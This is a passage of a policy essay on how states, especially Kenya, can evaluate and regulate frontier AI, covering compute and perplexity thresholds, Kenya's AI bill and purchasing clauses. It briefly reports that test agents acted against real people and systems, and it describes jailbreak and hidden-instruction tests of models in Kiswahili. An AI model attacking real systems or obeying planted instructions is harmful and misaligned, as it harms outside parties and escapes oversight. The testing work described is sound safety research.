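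The abstract is therefore right only if "evaluation" means running tests on a model and excludes assessing its risks. The practical difference may be small, since a company can hardly judge what a frontier model might do without testing it, but the Korean Act leaves the choice of tests largely to the company. The EU's Code also names dangers such as loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The Korean provisions concern broader harms to infrastructure, health, rights and finance, so a Korean company could assess all of these carefully without considering whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

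Korea's safety institute, like its counterparts elsewhere, has no enforcement powers, but the ministry does. An alarming test result could therefore lead to an order if the ministry learns of it and decides to act.

### Why a copied compute number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates this gain by comparing models' capabilities with their training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2026, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Korea's rules would not cover either of the later models, and about five weeks after the two-year mark, a model with the same capability would fall below the EU's threshold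 as well.

The compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and some of their models will be well behind the best. Korea's state-of-the-art condition would exclude these models, but it doesn't bring in efficient models below the threshold, because a model must meet both conditions.

Someone therefore has to keep revising the threshold. Korea put its threshold in a decree, which the government can change without a new law, and the European Commission can amend the EU's. If a country writes a foreign threshold into a statute and has nobody following the research, it may keep that threshold long after the original has changed, as Uruguay did with its questions.

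### Perplexity as a replacement

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

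Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits are meant to pace development, but a regulator could use the same measurements to decide which models need evaluation.

The main advantage of a perplexity threshold over a compute threshold is that perplexity falls whether a developer buys more chips or finds a better method. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. A threshold based only on compute could miss much of that acceleration if it came from better methods.

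Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but had doubts about the limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

Strong evidence supports the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A regulator relying on perplexity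 alone would have treated those two models almost alike.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this effect in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold for them, particularly if a cap made them put all their effort into later training. A perplexity threshold would also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly than a compute threshold.

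Developers could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so by this measure it would appear to be a very poor model. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but catching subtler versions would require experts to read the training code and data.

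Companies' figures can also differ for innocent reasons. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a shared test set.

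Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies and auditors could improve an imperfect standard over time. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better training methods, because companies could otherwise save up their discoveries and advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

Kaplan's objections apply differently if perplexity only decides which models need testing. Companies could still train any model they liked, so they would have less reason to shift their efforts to reinforcement learning. But the rule would still miss a model like o3, whose gains came after pretraining. Korea's rule covers only models that meet all of its conditions. A regulator would do better to require an evaluation when a model passes any one of several thresholds, for compute, perplexity or performance on tests.

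For a state without a frontier developer, perplexity is also harder to check than training compute. Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of training. To measure perplexity, they need text the model has never seen and a version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which companies often don't release.

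## Kenya, and the options for states with little technical capacity

Kenya hosts no frontier developer, but it has taken part in international testing of AI models since November 2024. It was the only African country to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the network's launch in San Francisco, where Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to a government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

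*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average budget of the network's institutes at $10 million, with a few dozen staff each. No such figures for Kenya appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the country has a dedicated evaluation body. The contributor lists for two of the network's joint tests seem to be ordered by country. If so, the same four people did Kenya's share of both.

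### Tests in Kiswahili

The network had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, led by Singapore, which tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The teams translated English prompts into nine other languages, including Kiswahili. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy or copying protected work. Others were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety instructions. Singapore ran the tests, another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

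On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Kiswahili, as in Japanese and Korean, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. The models sometimes warned Kiswahili speakers that a request was harmful and then gave them part of what they had asked for.

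The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. A Kenyan ministry couldn't use this to choose between them, because Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B and don't reveal which is which. They also warn that they ran the test only once per language and had few people check the answers. Both models were well behind the most advanced ones, so the results are more useful as evidence that safeguards can weaken in translation than as a guide to the models Kenyans use now.

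The next exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 tasks involving fraud and 79 involving leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the user made an innocent request, but a file contained hidden instructions to send money or private data to a stranger. The agent failed these tasks if it refused the request or obeyed the hidden instructions.

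Checking this work takes patience more than expensive equipment. If both agents attempted every task in Kiswahili, there would be 316 records to read. If each took ten minutes, two people could finish in less than a week. The exercise also included cybersecurity tests, led by Britain, but only three members of the network ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

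### A bill with strong penalties

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored, would have put duties on both providers and organisations that use AI. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes four risk classes, from minimal to unacceptable. High-risk systems include those used in health care, education, finance, employment and public administration. Before deploying one, the provider and the user would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights, and reduce any risks they found. They would also have to make its decisions explainable. Providers whose AI affected employment would have to assess how many jobs it might displace.

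Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that companies would have to keep records of training data, outputs and performance for at least five years. Providers of high-risk systems would also send a yearly compliance report to a new AI Commissioner, and its non-confidential parts would be public.

The commissioner could inspect systems, demand records and issue enforcement notices. Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the required risk assessment could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000 at 129 shillings to the dollar), two years in prison, or both. A Kenyan housing-benefit office would have had to assess its sorting software, appear in a public register and let the commissioner review the assessment. Peru's decree has none of these penalties and no such review.

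The bill would have done much less about frontier models. Its risk classes depend mainly on where an organisation uses a system, and its definitions include generative AI but not general-purpose models or a compute threshold. It defines a provider as someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. If a Nairobi start-up built a benefits assistant on an American model and sold it under its own brand, the start-up would be the provider. It would have to give the commissioner records of training data it had probably never seen, while the American developer might have no duties under the bill.

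In October 2026 the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Many Kenyan AI companies are small start-ups that adapt free tools for farming, health care or lending. The committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead 2026). As in Brazil, the version with penalties stalled. But the committee's stated concern was for companies, so it could have eased the duties for start-ups and kept them for ministries.

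The commissioner's office would also have needed money. The bill let it receive funds from the National Assembly as well as grants, gifts and donations, but the digest gives no amount and mentions no rule against gifts from AI companies.

Courts may act before Parliament does. iAfrica reports that on February 6 the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality. Courts strengthened environmental assessments in several countries, but they usually had a statute to enforce. Kenya's judges would have to rely on the constitution and the Data Protection Act of 2019.

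### What it takes to evaluate a frontier model

Kenya's contribution to the joint tests required language skills and knowledge of local fraud. A full evaluation of a frontier model requires much more:

- **Expert staff.** The team needs people who can write agent tests and others who understand the danger in question, such as biologists or security specialists. The EU's AI Office has around 140 staff, as Chowdhury and Das note, though they do much besides testing.
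- **Computing power.** Testers run the model thousands of times, either on their own chips or through the developer's paid service.
- **Developer access.** An ordinary customer can't see what the model does without its safeguards, or how the developer trained it.
- **A secure test environment.** Testers need to let the model attempt dangerous things without letting it reach anyone outside.
- **Legal power to act.** Without it, the government has to ask the company to fix whatever the testers find.

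The need for a secure environment became much clearer in July 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, two frontier developers reported that agents had acted against real people and systems during tests, in addition to the cases at Britain's AI Security Institute. To measure hacking ability, testers give an agent a target and the tools to attack it. If the test network is connected to the internet, the agent may attack a real company instead. A new institute would have to isolate its network, monitor the agent and be able to stop it at once. It would also need to know whom to call if the agent broke into a system abroad, such as a hospital's.

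The joint exercise on fraud and leaks avoided this problem by using simulated tools. When an agent "sent" money, the software returned a plausible reply and no money moved. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test less realistic. The compromise seems sensible for a small team, and simulation suits tests of fraud and privacy much better than tests of advanced hacking.

### Six options

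A state that can't meet all of these needs can still choose among cheaper arrangements, or combine them.

| Option | What it needs | Enforcement hook | Working example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Dozens of specialists, secure facilities, agreements with developers | None unless a law adds one | Britain's AI Security Institute | It never opens, or it finds a problem and can't act |
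| Duty to submit foreign evaluation reports | A law, a local contact for each company, a few expert readers | Approval refused or suspended | No clear one yet for frontier models | Companies remove the useful parts or leave the market |
| Shared regional body | A joint budget and an agreement between governments | Whatever members agree to enforce | The EU's AI Office | Members disagree, or don't pay |
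| Conditions in public purchasing | Standard clauses that agencies must use | Payment withheld, contract ended | Chile's bidding documents until December 2023 | Agencies acquire software without a tender |
| Incident reporting | A definition, a deadline and staff to read reports | Fine for a late or missing report | California's SB 53 | Foreign companies ignore it, or victims don't know AI was involved |
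| Tests in local languages and uses | Native speakers, free test software, modest computing | None unless approval or payment depends on the result | The network's Kiswahili tests | Nobody publishes the results or acts on them |

A national institute is the most expensive option and the easiest to announce without building. Ghana's AI strategy, launched in October 2023, promised a Responsible AI Office, but the office still didn't exist in April 2026, according to Chowdhury and Das. Even a well-staffed institute may only have the power to advise, like most existing ones. Still, every other option works better if the government employs a few people, perhaps five, who can read a technical report and notice what is missing. A team of that size is closer to what Kenya seems to have.

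Foreign reports are the cheapest way to learn about the most dangerous capabilities, because someone else has already done the testing. But companies don't always produce the reports they are required to. New York City requires employers who use hiring algorithms to have them audited for bias every year, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit. A small state will have even more trouble getting reports from companies on another continent.

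Countries can share the cost through a regional body. Ten governments paying $1 million each could match the average institute's budget, and a developer has more reason to cooperate with ten markets together than with one. The African Union already has an AI strategy covering its 55 members. The difficulty is deciding what to do after a bad result. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, for example, lets each party decide how to deal with companies. An African or Latin American body would be more useful if its members agreed in advance which findings would lead them all to suspend a model.

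Purchasing rules should cover every way of acquiring software, including free trials and gifts, because rules that covered only tenders would have missed most of the systems in the Chilean audit. Development banks and foundations could attach similar conditions to grants and loans, as lenders have long done with environmental assessments. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that requires independent evaluation of the AI it pays for, and they report that the World Bank's environmental and social framework doesn't mention AI. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most AI research funding in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, so these conditions could have a lot of influence there, though they would also let outsiders decide what Kenya tests.

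Incident reporting costs little, but the existing models have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules which found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually, or requires reports of near misses. Small incidents matter a great deal in a benefits system. If 400 claimants each wait six weeks for rent money, each delay may be too small to count as a serious incident. A small state could take reports from tenants' groups, hospitals and its own officials as well as from developers, and have one person look for patterns.

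A country like Kenya can contribute local tests that others can't easily supply. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, supported one crowdsourced collection, the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, in African languages and mixtures of languages, and the organisers kept 4,216 that others could reproduce. As tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out, the collection doesn't show which models fail, so someone still has to run the tests on the models that ministries use and publish the scores by name.

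These tests would provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But a ministry could require a minimum score before buying a model, which would give the local test results a practical consequence they now lack.

### Making a foreign report count

Suppose a benefits office in a small state replaces its sorting software with an AI assistant that reads claimants' documents and answers their questions. A local company built the assistant on a foreign frontier model. Evaluators abroad have tested the model and written a report, but the report has no legal effect in the small state. The following clauses would give it legal effect.

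1. No public body may use a general-purpose model, whether it buys the model, receives it free or gets it inside another product, until the regulator approves that use.
2. The supplier must provide every evaluation report that the developer has published or given to a foreign authority. It must also list what the developer removed and say whether the conclusions depend on it.
3. Each report must identify the version, safeguards and languages that the evaluators tested. A significant update requires new evidence.
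4. A named official must decide in writing within 30 days. If the official doesn't answer, the office may not use the model.
5. If tests show a failure rate above a published limit, or a foreign authority restricts the model for safety reasons, public bodies must stop using it within seven days. The minister can make an exception only by publishing the reasons.
6. The office may then end the contract without penalty, and it must always be able to process claims by hand.
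7. The regulator must publish its decision and a summary of the evidence. Anyone the system affects can ask a court to enforce these rules.

Suppose the limit is 5%, and the danger is that hidden instructions in an uploaded document will make the assistant reveal another claimant's data. The foreign evaluators ran 100 tests in English and found two leaks. Because the third clause requires the supplier to state the test language, the regulator notices that nobody has tested Kiswahili, which most claimants use. It runs the same 100 tests in Kiswahili and finds 11 leaks. Under the fifth clause, the office can't use the assistant in Kiswahili until the supplier fixes it.

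The regulator also needs someone who understands small samples. Eleven leaks in 100 tests are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, so the model is unlikely to have failed by chance. Two leaks are consistent with a true rate of roughly 1% to 7%, so the model may have passed in English only by chance. The regulator should ask for more tests before relying on that result.

Several of these clauses address problems found in the impact assessment cases. The first covers gifts and bundled software, which Chile's tenders missed. Under the fourth, an official who ignores the file delays the launch, whereas a Uruguayan office can ignore Agesic's guide and launch anyway. Publication and the right to go to court give claimants a role that most of the borrowed assessments left out.

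Kenya's bill already contained some of the necessary powers, including the power to demand records and issue orders, but its confidentiality clause would have needed to change. The law firm Oraro warned that the clause covered any information the commissioner's office obtained, and could make it impossible to publish even an annual report. A regulator bound by the clause might be unable to tell anyone about a worrying foreign evaluation it received.

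The clauses work only if the supplier wants the business. A developer could decide that a small country's benefits office isn't worth the paperwork, and officials might then use the model through personal accounts, where no clause applies. The right to withhold payment is also of little use if the service is free. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries, which includes credits for Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think it will pay for real services but will also make many of them dependent on a single company. A clinic that relies on donated credits would find it hard to switch the model off, even after a poor evaluation.

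The clauses cover only government use. To protect people who use the same model on their phones, the state would need the kind of powers over companies that South Korea has, and a market valuable enough that the companies would not want to lose it.

### What should a small state examine first?

A government with five qualified people can't both examine every welfare algorithm and test frontier models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think it should start with the systems already used to make decisions about its people. They counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of such systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and South-East Asia in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin American governments alone.

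Their strongest evidence is an audit that its commissioners never released. In 2019 and 2020, their organisation, Eticas, examined a Latin American system that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. The developers chose to predict whether a child would enter a programme involving separation from the family, because that was easier to predict than whether someone was violating the child's rights. The system therefore tended to find children who resembled those the authorities already knew about.

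The developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, which means that if you picked one child who was later separated and one who wasn't, the model would rank the first as riskier 94% of the time. But the system raised alerts only for the 5% of children it ranked as riskiest, and those alerts caught only 73% of the children who were separated. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated, so among 100,000 children, the system would raise 5,000 alerts, catching 219 of the 300 who were separated and missing the other 81. A caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 figure might well assume that a child without an alert was safe. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of the training data.

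This kind of work can also be cheap. With funding from Germany's development agency, Eticas carried out lighter assessments of 13 systems in Africa and Asia-Pacific, four of them in Kenya, and in every one it found risks that the developers could act on. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the shortage is of funding rather than capacity. They have an interest in that conclusion, since Eticas sells audits, and they admit that the work was inexpensive partly because they had already done several hundred audits and assessments, so a new team in Nairobi would be slower. They also describe the safety institutes as concerned only with frontier dangers, which isn't quite fair, since the institutes' network has tested fraud and privacy in Kiswahili.

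The policy analyst Anton Leicht makes a similar recommendation for a different reason. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that countries without a frontier developer have little hope of controlling how companies build models, and should govern how people use them. The EU has the best chance of any such jurisdiction, yet it has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically risky. The United States treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, so an international agreement is unlikely to bind it. If the EU struggles to make an American developer change a model, Kenya is unlikely to manage it alone. However, the EU's delays are weaker evidence than they appear, because they mostly concern high-risk uses, and the Act's duties for the most capable models began on time.

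Others reply that frontier models pose risks to every country, including those with no say over the models. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The developer controls the training data and safety training that determine whether a model can produce such images, but people can then produce them wherever the model is available. A rule about use in Kenya would apply only after the harm had become possible. The same is true of hacking. The Kenyan government evidently sees these dangers as its own concern, since in December 2026 one of its committees proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyber threats, including deepfakes (Whitehead, 2026).

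I think this reply is right about the danger, but it doesn't follow that Kenya should test for it.

If Britain has already tested whether a model can help someone make a weapon, Kenya would gain little from having five people in Nairobi repeat the test, and they would first have to build a secure place to do it. Kenya would gain more from a right to see the British results, a plan for responding to attacks, and a way to stop its own ministries from using a model that failed.

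Kenya would still have some useful work to do on the models themselves. If a jailbreak works in Kiswahili but not in English, a developer may not find out until a Kiswahili speaker reports it. The fix could also protect users in Tanzania and Uganda.

Nobody abroad is likely to examine Kenya's digital lenders either. These lenders score borrowers on their transactions, behaviour, social networks and phone data, according to the University of Nairobi (2026). The central bank's 2022 regulations acknowledge this kind of lending but don't regulate how automated lending decisions are made. An auditor could start with outcomes, comparing who was refused and who repaid. This wouldn't require a secure laboratory or an American developer's permission.
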